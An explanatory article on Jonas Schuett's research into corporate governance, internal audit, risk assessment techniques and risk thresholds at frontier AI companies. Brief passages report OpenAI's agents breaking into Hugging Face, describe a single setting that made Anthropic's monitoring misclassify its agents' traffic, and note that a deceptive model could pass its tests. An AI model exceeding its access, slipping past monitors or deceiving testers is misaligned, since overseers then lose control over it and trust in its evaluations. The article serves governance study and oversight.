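# Jonas Schuett's work on corporate governance and risk management at AGI companies

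## Who Schuett is and what the program tries to do

Jonas Schuett is a legal scholar who studies how the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) should manage risk. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had to decide who is responsible for risk, how to assess it in advance, and how much is too much to accept. Schuett argues that AI companies should adopt much of these industries' practice instead of inventing their own. He published most of this work as Jonas Schuett and his recent papers as Jonas Freund.

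Schuett holds a law degree from Heidelberg University and a doctorate in law from Goethe University Frankfurt. He also serves on an expert group on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly high-income countries. He was previously an expert advisor on AI at the UK Cabinet Office, a research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and a policy intern at Google DeepMind, according to the OECD's *Jonas Schuett* profile. He then joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, which set up a Risk Management Team under him in 2025. That year, GovAI's researchers received a growing number of requests for advice from AI companies writing safety policies and from government bodies writing public policy, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Schuett himself regularly advises both companies and government bodies, according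 to GovAI's *Jonas Freund* profile. GovAI names no clients there, so his influence on any one company's policy is hard to trace.

### The gap he starts from

The program concerns AGI companies, whose stated goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples. Schuett uses the term "AGI lab" in his earlier papers and "frontier AI developer" in his later ones. Frontier AI refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models.

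By 2023 these companies were already assessing some models before release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing GPT-4. Schuett (2023) called this level of scrutiny commendable in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, but he criticized the organizational structure around such work. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* that, based on public information, AGI labs did not seem to have a chief risk officer, the executive accountable for a company's risk management process. They also did not seem to have a board risk committee, a group of directors who oversee risk, or an internal audit team, which checks independently of management whether risk management works.

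That finding needs a correction for the largest firms. Schuett and colleagues counted Microsoft and Meta among the AGI labs, but a few months earlier, in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett had noted that the big technology companies all seemed to have internal auditors. He criticized those auditors for often neglecting the risks AI poses to society. Medium-sized labs such as OpenAI usually seemed to have neither internal auditors nor a dedicated risk management team.

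Schuett concedes that a company may have such structures without publishing them, or may call them something else. Later evidence also suggests that companies lack these structures, but it too is limited to published documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which they explain how they will assess and reduce severe risks. The median score for risk governance was 20%, and eight of the 12 companies got zero for executive risk officers.

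### Boards, managers and the steps of risk management

A company's managers, led by the chief executive, run the business. Its board of directors sets priorities, oversees the risks the company takes and can replace the executives. But non-executive directors work part-time and get most of their information from the executives they supervise. Economists call this a principal–agent problem.

In November 2023, for example, directors at OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who they reportedly felt had withheld important information. They then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett treats the episode as a cautionary tale, but says it is hard to tell what internal auditors would have changed.

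Risk governance consists of the roles, reporting lines and committees through which a company oversees its risk management. Enterprise risk management is broader and involves managing all of a company's risks together, so that no team wrongly assumes another is handling a danger. Schuett found no enterprise risk management at the AGI companies. OpenAI's Preparedness team handled only catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and a Google DeepMind council dealt mostly with the company's ethics principles. Enterprise risk management was also unfamiliar in the field, and a quarter of the experts in the 2023 survey answered "I don't know" when asked whether AGI labs should adopt it.

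At most big technology companies, risk managers try to protect the company from lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Schuett wants to use the same methods to reduce harm to the public. The two aims overlap, since a company that prevents an accident also avoids the lawsuit, but a risk that barely harms the company may greatly harm everyone else.

For the work of judging a particular risk, Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, follow ISO 31000, an international standard that divides risk assessment into three steps. Take a model that might help someone make a biological weapon:

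1. The company identifies the risk. It asks who might misuse the model, and by what route.
2. It analyzes the risk. It works out what an attacker would still need, which safeguards stand in the way, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm would follow.
3. It evaluates the risk, which means deciding whether that combination of likelihood and severity is acceptable.

If the answer is no, the company moves on to treatment, which the standard keeps separate from assessment. It might filter the model's answers, restrict who can use the model or withhold it, and then assess the risk that remains. Koessler and Schuett want companies to do this before they train a model as well as before they release it, since an unreleased model can do damage if someone steals it.

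Evaluation is the easiest step to leave implicit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, such as, in their hypothetical example, a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon. In 2024 they found no company with clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. Without such limits, nobody can check a company's decision to release a model against a stated standard.

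### From experiment to law

Schuett does not expect AGI companies to adopt all this simply because a paper recommends it. In 2023 he and his colleagues sketched what they called a "simple model" of how a governance practice becomes binding:

1. Companies try out different ways of governing themselves.
2. Some of these come to count as best practice.
3. Standard-setting bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), draw on best practice when they write standards.
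4. Lawmakers give the standards legal force.

In the European Union, the last two steps are linked. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) analyzes a draft of the EU's AI Act. The Act sets fairly vague risk management requirements for high-risk AI systems. European technical standards, called harmonised standards, fill in the details, and a company can show that it meets a legal requirement by complying with the matching standard. The people who write these standards therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

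Schuett and colleagues add that the steps often happen in parallel. Their sketch does not include a reason for companies to start experimenting. Elsewhere Schuett suggests that publicity could be one, because the first AGI company to set up an internal audit team would look responsible and get most of the credit. In banking, the motive was the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which regulators began recommending the three lines of defense, a way of dividing risk duties inside a company. Schuett does not want to rely on companies volunteering, and argues that regulation will eventually be necessary.

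His main papers belong to different steps on this route. He and his colleagues assigned only the 2023 survey to a step themselves. The other placements below are inferences from each paper's recommendations and their intended audience.

- December 2022, step one: Schuett proposed ways for AI companies to implement the three lines of defense.
- December 2022, steps three and four: Schuett interpreted the risk management article of the draft AI Act, partly to inform the standards that would accompany it.
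- May 2023, step two: Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts which of 50 practices AGI labs should follow.
- May 2023, step one: Schuett made the case for internal audit, in an article he later revised for the journal *Risk Analysis*.
- July 2023, step one: Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries and suggested how AGI companies could use them.
- June 2024, steps one and four: Koessler and colleagues urged companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, and named regulators as the most legitimate people to set them in the end.
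- 2025, step two: Researchers in GovAI's risk management program examined how outsiders could check whether companies keep to their safety frameworks, criticized policies that let a company lower its safeguards because of what competitors release, and surveyed experts on thresholds.
- January 2026, step two: Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper that GovAI lists among Schuett's publications, set out a vision of outside auditors who verify AI developers' claims about safety and security.
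- September 2026, steps one and two: Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with Schuett as a co-author under the name Freund, asked AGI companies to give independent evaluators access like that of employees.

The last of these papers followed real experiments. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, worked inside OpenAI for six days after OpenAI's agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then committed to hosting evaluators in this way.

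Charnock and colleagues addressed the questions the trials had left open, such as how long evaluators should stay and who should be told of serious findings. They recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They also cited legal precedents from the United States, where nuclear plants and banks already admit inspectors to their premises. In this case, experiments came before an attempt at best practice, as in the four-step account, although a break-in added to the urgency.

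### What borrowing can and cannot do

Schuett writes that established risk management "might not be sufficient" for AGI companies, but that they "should not skip this obvious first step". He says they also need tools that other industries don't have, such as techniques for making models behave as intended and tests for dangerous capabilities. Koessler and Schuett expect risk professionals in other industries to find their ten techniques obvious. They see this as a strength of the paper, because they wrote it to make sure that AGI companies know what other industries do.

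A claim this modest is hard to refute, but it matters only if the borrowed practices help at an AI company, and there are reasons to doubt that they will. Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. Models can develop dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted. The pace is also different. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), which builds on Schuett's argument, cites an estimate of one major model release roughly every 110 days, so about three releases would fall between annual audits.

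In 2022, Schuett himself wrote that findings from other industries might not carry over to AI companies. These companies are structurally different because of their special focus on research, he argued, and a general-purpose technology brings broader risks than other products do. His answer was that an AI company should ask how to implement the three lines of defense effectively rather than whether they are effective. But a company can hardly tell good implementation from bad without some evidence of what works, and Schuett acknowledged that his own case was theoretical and often relied on plausibility.

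The doubt is weakest for reporting lines, because part-time directors depend on executives at an AGI company just as they do at a bank, and the people who build a model have strong incentives to release it quickly, whatever the technology. It is strongest for techniques that assume a particular kind of failure. Koessler and Schuett found more than 100 techniques in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and kept ten. They dropped many that engineers had developed to test hardware reliability, because they thought hardware failure much less critical for catastrophic risks from AI. They also dropped those meant to keep people reliable at routine tasks, because no mistake in a routine task at an AGI company in 2023 seemed able to cause a catastrophe.

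Koessler and Schuett said companies should reconsider the techniques in that second exclusion if employees ever had the job of overseeing a dangerous AI system. By September 2026, Charnock and colleagues wanted outside evaluators to examine whether AGI companies properly review the alarms that their monitoring systems raise about their own AI agents. Reviewing such alarms is routine work of the kind Koessler and Schuett had in mind, so the techniques they excluded may now be worth reconsidering.

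## Who manages risk inside an AI company

In 2022 Schuett proposed that AI companies use the three lines of defense model to decide who is responsible for managing risk. The model divides risk duties among those who run the business, those who support and challenge them, and internal auditors. He used the 2020 version from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association. Without a clear division of duties, if staff wrongly dismissed an alarm about one of the company's own AI agents, the researchers who built the agent, the lawyers and the policy team could each assume that someone else was responsible.

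Nobody is sure where the model came from, and theories range from the military to sport. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions Schuett found date from 2003.

### The three lines at a lab and at a large technology company

Schuett's proposal differs for medium-sized research labs, such as OpenAI, and big technology companies, such as Microsoft, mainly because the big companies already have some of the proposed teams.

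| Duty | Research lab | Big technology company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First line: own the risk | Leads of individual research projects, and above them an executive such as the chief scientific officer | Managers of individual AI products, and above them an executive such as the chief technology officer |
| Second line: support and challenge | A new risk team, or staff elsewhere who take on the task, plus legal and compliance | The existing risk team, with harm to society added to its duties, plus legal and compliance |
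| Third line: check both and report to the board | A new internal audit team, or at least one person | Members of the existing internal audit team who specialize in AI |

Research and product leads do most of the risk management. They assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the board. Schuett advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between several executives, because that dilutes it.

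The risk team writes policies and templates, trains staff and provides expertise that researchers lack. It also monitors how well the leads manage risk, using measures such as the number of incidents. The team reports to the chief risk officer. Lawyers share this supporting role if they advise, but those responsible for compliance are part of the first line.

Internal auditors assess everyone else's work, including how the company has set up the three lines. They can do the audit themselves, hire an outside firm, or engage a red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

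Many AI companies also have safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, but Schuett would generally not give them the job of challenging the research leads, because in practice they rarely think of risk management as their responsibility. He also suggests workshops to change their minds, so his objection seems to be more about habit than principle. A stronger reason, which he doesn't give, is that safety researchers often design the safeguards that a risk team has to question. But a risk team without them may not understand the research well enough to challenge it.

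### A constructed example

In a hypothetical case, a lab wants to release a model, and its research lead must find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The lead's team asks it 300 questions about dangerous experiments. The model refuses to answer 290 of them, so the lead records a low risk. The test is weak because it measures how often the model refuses, not whether it is able to answer. Someone who steals the model or tricks it into answering might still get the information.

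1. The research lead should catch the mistake, because nobody is closer to the work. A better test would use a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. But the lead also wants to meet the release date.
2. The risk team should ask whether a dangerous model would have failed this test. If the lead won't repeat it, the chief risk officer can take the dispute to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. But if the team sees only a summary that says "low risk", it may not notice that there is anything to dispute.
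3. The internal auditors should ask for the full transcripts and find the refusals. They should also ask why the risk team accepted a summary. The head of internal audit then tells the board's audit committee that the test can't support its conclusion.

The board now has a report from the chief risk officer that the risk is low, and one from the head of internal audit on how far to trust that judgment. The directors can ask for a new test, press for a delay or, in the extreme case, replace the chief executive. This depends on the auditors doing their review before the release, and the model does not require them to examine every test.

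### Three benefits and the objections to them

Schuett claims that the model would help a company close gaps in its coverage of risks, find practices that don't work, and keep its board informed.

A gap arises when nobody is responsible for a risk, or when the responsible person lacks the time or knowledge to manage it. Schuett concedes that gaps might be rare or minor, but replies that a public database of AI incidents contains several that it classes as moderate or severe. He has no data showing that gaps caused them. Some critics think the model itself blurs responsibility. Davies and Zhivitskaya, whose 2018 study of the model Schuett draws on, put the complaint this way: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Schuett's design partly answers this complaint by making one executive responsible for the risks of research or products and one responsible for the risk management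 process.

He considers the search for ineffective practices one of the best arguments for the model. Schuett would not rely on any assurance from AI companies that they already take great care when the stakes are high, because people can still make mistakes or deliberately get around careful procedures. Critics call the model bureaucratic and costly, but he thinks a company should accept some duplicated work to avoid gaps in managing catastrophic risks.

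The benefit to the board is the hardest to defend, because the model depends on people passing on bad news. Two critics, Arndorfer and Minto, studied its failures in finance and found that the people taking risks often had incentives to put profit first, while the staff meant to challenge them were too close to them or lacked the skills. Zhivitskaya adds that a risk team may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show. Internal auditors can investigate for themselves, but people in other industries often complain that auditors step in too late or side with management.

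Schuett answers that these failings come from how a company sets up its auditors and whom it hires, not from internal audit itself. His answer is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test because any failure can be blamed on poor implementation. Arndorfer and Minto would add supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. Schuett doubts that more lines would help and notes that companies and regulators don't want another restructuring.

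### What the evidence shows

In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organization followed the model, although this figure excludes respondents who didn't know it. In 2021, 88% of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland reported using it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. Both surveys asked auditors, so they provide little evidence about companies without internal audit.

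Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. A study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked the practices of the first two lines to better financial performance, but that doesn't show that they reduce risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. But the sample is small, and an audit may make managers feel safer without reducing risk. Other studies associate internal audit with stronger financial controls and fraud prevention, but in those areas auditors can compare records with known rules, while tests for dangerous capabilities have no settled rules.

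Schuett suggests that evidence is lacking partly because researchers can't run randomized trials on how companies organize themselves, and partly because companies implement the model so differently that they are hard to compare. He credits the second reason to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model.

### The case for internal auditors

Internal audit has the best evidence of the three lines, and it is also the one Schuett went on to defend at length. In his later article, he argues that AGI companies need it because their methods for assessing risk are new and likely to contain flaws. He gives four reasons to distrust a company's tests of its own models, and suggests what auditors could do about each:

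- A company may not test for some dangerous capabilities at all. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and find out what its competitors test for.
- Results in the laboratory may not predict how a model behaves in the world. Auditors could try to predict later results from early ones, to learn how much trust the tests deserve.
- The people who run tests during training often built the model, and may play down bad results. Auditors could sit in on the discussions and challenge biased readings.
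- Most tests record only what a model does, so a model that could deceive its testers might pass. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception.

Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at the time committed the companies to pause if safeguards were inadequate. A pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. An auditor who reads the documents and interviews staff might notice when a company is following its framework only as a formality.

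Schuett suggests that auditors also receive reports from whistleblowers, which they don't usually do. For example, an engineer might believe that a model is dangerous while the research lead threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. Auditors are independent of the lead but still work for the company, so the engineer could inform the board through them without leaking sensitive details.

Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction. It could have delayed GPT-4 by weeks or months if auditors had found serious flaws in OpenAI's six months of checks. He thinks such delays can also benefit the company, and cites the $100 billion that Alphabet lost in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example shows that rushing can be expensive, but Bard's mistakes were more embarrassing than dangerous, and investors may not punish a company for a risk that falls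 on other people.

The second limit is capture, in which senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Schuett therefore wants outsiders involved as well, including external auditors, red teams and ethics boards. In 2022 he had suggested that an ethics board independent of management could take on some of the third line's duties. Finally, few candidates know both auditing and AI, so companies would have to train auditors in AI, or AI governance experts in auditing.

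Schuett left open what the auditors would do from day to day. Gomez and colleagues took up that question in December 2025. They distinguish three kinds of audit:

| Kind of audit | What auditors check | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and filters that block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, protection against theft and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium |
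| Governance | Who decides on a release, and whether bad news reaches the board | Slowly | Low |

A governance audit is the cheapest kind, but it can miss the most serious problem. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had documented its risks and incident procedures but had not fixed known weaknesses. In the constructed example, a governance audit might find that the right people signed off on the biological weapons test, while an audit of the model would be more likely to reveal that the test was weak.

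Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive material can then stay inside the company, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. A company could also begin with an outside provider. The British bank Monzo did so in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

They suggest auditing governance yearly and fast-changing areas more often, with automated checks where possible. After an incident, auditors could do a rapid review in six to eight weeks. Even this review would take up to half of the 110 days between major model releases, and it would give only limited assurance.

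Auditors who see only policies can judge only what the company intends. To find out what happens in practice, they need interviews and incident records, and for some questions, logs or the model itself. Because such access increases the risk of theft, Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms and time limits. OpenAI has already given Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, time-limited access to the written reasoning of two of its models. These recommendations rest on auditing standards and comparisons with other industries, since there is hardly any experience from AGI companies to learn from.

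### Why insiders and outsiders both have a place

An outside auditor could also inform the board, and would be harder for managers to capture. In 2022 Schuett argued that outside auditors should supplement internal audit rather than replace it, because they may lack context, companies may refuse to show them sensitive information, and their audits usually show only a single moment.

How much an outside audit is worth therefore depends on what the auditors could see. Brundage and colleagues, with Schuett among several dozen co-authors who do not necessarily endorse every claim, propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear:

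- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and has them look at risks across the whole company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Level 3 takes still less on trust, and is not yet feasible.
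- Level 4 would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

At today's level, a company that wanted to mislead its auditors might succeed. Auditors also have a reason to be lenient if the company pays them. Brundage and colleagues call for other ways to fund audits and for waiting periods when people move between auditors and AI companies.

Charnock and colleagues see embedded assessments, which give outsiders employee-like access, as a way to share context and sensitive information with them under the company's own security. If such assessments can also run continuously, they greatly weaken all three of the reasons Schuett gave in 2022.

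The early trials give some support. At Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting made the company's systems misclassify traffic from its own AI agents, so that monitoring was much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The investigation at OpenAI was more limited. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

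Charnock and colleagues want each company to make a senior employee accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Internal auditors would report in much the same way, but evaluators would also publish their findings, and the company could remove only sensitive details. Employees might tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management.

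These advantages last only as long as the company cooperates. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a voluntary system exposes participating companies to lawsuits and bad publicity, while those that refuse are shielded. They also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before the evaluators publish, which would weaken the assessment when it mattered most. Their minimum scope covers only how a company monitors and restricts its AI agents and whether its models behave as intended. An internal auditor can examine the rest of risk management too, and answers to a board that management can't simply withdraw from.

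### What companies have adopted

By 2025, companies had mostly published single pieces of this structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each piece according to what a company commits to on paper:

- Anthropic had the clearest equivalent of a chief risk officer (75%). Its Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to train or release models and also oversees compliance with the safety framework. The scorers could not tell whether this person belonged to the first line or the second.
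- OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and advises management (90%), although management can decide without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review management's decisions, and the board can reverse them (also 90%).
- G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had the only formal risk committee of managers (90%). It also had the firmest commitment to external audits (90%).
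- Microsoft did best on internal audit, with only 50%, because it was unclear whether its auditors would examine AI risks or just compliance with procedures. Seven companies scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

No company described a central team that coordinates all its AI risk management. Meta and Amazon got zeros because their safety frameworks give internal auditors no part in managing AI risk, though both companies may still have internal auditors. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve a weak test if the right people had signed off on it.

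Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its planned sale of shares to the public, describes who will control the board to which any internal auditors would report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by financially disinterested trustees, generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

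In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators. If he is right about the Trust, the founders, whose work internal auditors would check, could override the body that appoints most of the people overseeing those auditors, provided the employees supported them. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to test whether the power to pause a release would hold if Anthropic missed a revenue target. Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq, whose governance rules did not explicitly mention the three lines when Schuett checked them in 2022.

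## How a company can assess a catastrophic risk and judge whether it is acceptable

An auditor can check a company's risk assessment only if the company has a method for making one. To find methods, Koessler and Schuett started with IEC 31010, an international standard that describes popular risk assessment techniques, then added techniques from the industries they studied.

Besides the techniques for hardware and routine tasks, Koessler and Schuett excluded those that cover only harm to the company itself, such as value at risk, which measures how much money a firm could lose in normal market conditions. They also excluded techniques that neglect unlikely disasters. Among the rest, they preferred techniques that deal with interactions between events, combine the views of people with different expertise, and are forward-looking. They generally preferred describing risks in words rather than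 numbers, but thought companies should at least try to estimate likelihoods.

| Step | Technique | Purpose | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identify | Scenario analysis | Develop several possible futures and look for the risks in each | Recommended |
| Identify | Fishbone method | Work backward from a bad event to its causes by repeatedly asking why | Recommended |
| Identify | Typologies and taxonomies | Sort known risks into categories, which can reveal missing ones | Strongly recommended |
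| Analyze | Causal mapping | Draw how causes and consequences affect each other | Recommended |
| Analyze | Delphi technique | Collect and combine expert forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Analyze | Cross-impact analysis | Estimate how one event changes the likelihood of others | Encouraged |
| Analyze | Bow tie analysis | Match safeguards to the causes and consequences of a bad event | Recommended |
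| Analyze | System-theoretic process analysis | Find out how the controls on a complex system could fail | Encouraged |
| Evaluate | Checklists | Let staff judge the risks of frequent decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluate | Risk matrices | Rank risks by likelihood and severity | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett's selection is not entirely consistent. They excluded Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a calculation many times with random inputs, because it tends to give too little weight to unlikely disasters. But cross-impact analysis, which they included, usually relies on Monte Carlo simulation, so it may miss the same disasters, as they acknowledge.

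### Estimating likelihood with the Delphi technique

The Delphi technique began as a military forecasting method. Before releasing a model, a company might use it like this:

1. The company writes precise questions, such as how likely a competitor is to release a similar model within six months.
2. It sends them to a panel of experts, from a handful to a hundred or more, who answer separately and give their reasons.
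3. It shows everyone the answers and reasons, without names.
4. The experts revise their answers. The company repeats the last two steps until they agree or stop changing their minds, usually after two to four rounds.

Because nobody knows who gave which answer, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one. For near-term forecasts, the technique is usually more accurate than averaging people's separate answers or holding an unstructured discussion. Koessler and Schuett found only one study of its long-term accuracy. In that study, a panel predicted changes in the US mental health profession over 30 years and was right about whether 14 of 18 scenarios would happen.

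That is a respectable score, but AI catastrophes lack the history that an established profession can extrapolate from. Koessler and Schuett warn companies not to take the results at face value. A thorough exercise can also take months, and outside experts may need confidential information that a company won't give them.

### Mapping safeguards with a bow tie

A bow tie diagram shows which safeguards could prevent a bad event and which could limit the damage afterwards. It runs from left to right:

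causes → preventive controls → bad event → reactive controls → consequences

One of Koessler and Schuett's examples is a user who gets around the limits on how much a customer can use a model. The company puts this event in the middle of the diagram. It puts the causes on the left, such as opening many accounts or stealing other customers' access keys. Preventive controls, such as identity checks and a limit for each internet address, go between the causes and the event. The consequences go on the right. For example, the user might collect enough answers to train another model. Automatic alerts, human review and the power to suspend accounts could reduce that damage.

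The diagram is useful because it shows where controls are missing, for example between stolen keys and the event. More elaborate diagrams also show what could disable a control, such as reviewers receiving more alerts than they can read.

Bow tie diagrams are quick to draw, but they treat each cause as the start of a separate, linear chain of events. They can't show how causes combine, so Koessler and Schuett consider them unsuitable for problems such as competition between companies. Some diagrams also need strong protection because an attacker could use them as a guide.

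### Ranking risks with a matrix

To build a risk matrix, a company makes one scale for likelihood over a stated period and another for severity, usually with three to five points each. It then assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity, and can add rules, such as always treating risks in the top category.

A simple way to set priorities is to multiply the two scores. A constructed example shows how badly this can go wrong:

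| | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Likelihood × severity | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk A | 10% | 100 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 10 |
| Risk B | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1,000 |

Risk B has 100 times as many expected deaths as risk A but less than half the score. The scores only rank risks, and the steps between them differ in size. From A to B, the severity score rises from 3 to 5 while the number of deaths rises 10,000-fold.

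The company could avoid this mistake by making every step on both scales a factor of ten and adding the scores. Risk B would then be four steps more severe than risk A and two steps less likely, so its total would be two points higher, which matches the true factor of 100. But a severity scale from one death to a million would need seven points, and the company would still have to estimate the 0.1%.

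Koessler and Schuett suggest giving severity more weight than likelihood, and they don't recommend multiplying the two scores. They also suggest adding a "global" category above "catastrophic". They repeat criticisms from IEC 31010 itself. Because the scale only ranks risks, two risks in the lowest category don't add up to one in the next. The result also depends on how finely the company divides its risks. If it splits a 10% risk into ten routes of about 1% each, every route may look minor.

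When nobody can estimate a risk's likelihood, Koessler and Schuett suggest assessing vulnerability instead, meaning how exposed people would be given the safeguards in place. A bow tie analysis can help with this assessment. They strongly recommend risk matrices because matrices are easy to use and allow comparisons between very different risks. But an ordinary matrix may rank unlikely catastrophes too low, so for those risks the recommendation makes sense only with their changes to the matrix.

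They add that companies should combine several of the ten techniques, and that any of them can create a false sense of security if the people using it lack training. They also point out that assessing a risk may be easier than acting on the results.

### From risk thresholds to capability thresholds

Koessler and Schuett assumed that a company had already decided how much risk it would accept. A year later, Koessler and colleagues examined that decision and compared two kinds of limit.

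A risk threshold is a limit on the risk of harm. For example, a company might decide that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company has to add safeguards or stop. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advise companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

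In an example with invented numbers, a company decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. Its analysts expect ten groups without expert help to attempt such an attack each year. They estimate that a model able to guide a group through every step would raise each group's chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. The added risk is about 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 points, or five times the limit. The company therefore sets its capability threshold at the ability to guide non-experts through every step. Before it releases a model that crosses the threshold, it requires safeguards that remove at least 80% of the added risk.

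Testers can roughly check what a model is able to do, but not how many groups would attempt an attack. If the true number is one, the added risk is 0.05 points and the model is within the limit even without safeguards. A company that applied the risk threshold directly to each release could pick whichever guess allowed the release. A capability threshold makes the company commit to a guess beforehand, but it doesn't make the guess more accurate. Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

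### What experts think of thresholds

In September and October 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford surveyed experts about these ideas (*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). They invited 379 people, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and between 112 and 161 people answered each one. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

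| Statement | Mean score |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a risk threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes risk thresholds difficult to use | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model | 1.22 |
| The limits of model tests make capability thresholds difficult to use | 1.21 |
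| Companies should pause if they cross a capability threshold without adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Companies should use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The results only partly support Koessler and colleagues. Experts agreed more strongly that risk thresholds should inform releases than that they should help set capability thresholds, although the paper had emphasized the second use more. The experts were also about as worried about testing capabilities as about estimating risks, which weakens the argument that capability thresholds are easier to evaluate. Their average response was exactly zero on whether a company should automatically withhold a model that exceeds a risk threshold.

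Respondents from the private sector were the least enthusiastic. On average, they slightly disagreed (−0.08) that capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds, while other respondents agreed (0.70). They were also much less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. But they made up only about a fifth of the sample.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask survey respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and may have implied that they were. Most of the people they invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts. The survey is therefore better evidence of what such experts want from thresholds than of whether thresholds work.

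Respondents also tended to agree (0.97) that a company should write a safety case when a model crosses a capability threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Schuett co-wrote a template for safety cases that argue a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities.

Companies put their thresholds in their safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which Schuett co-wrote, offers a way to grade these frameworks and finds that they typically have the same main components as established standards such as ISO 31000. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies differ in how they define thresholds, how often they test, how much margin they leave below a threshold and what they promise to do after crossing it.

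### Comparing a model with its competitors

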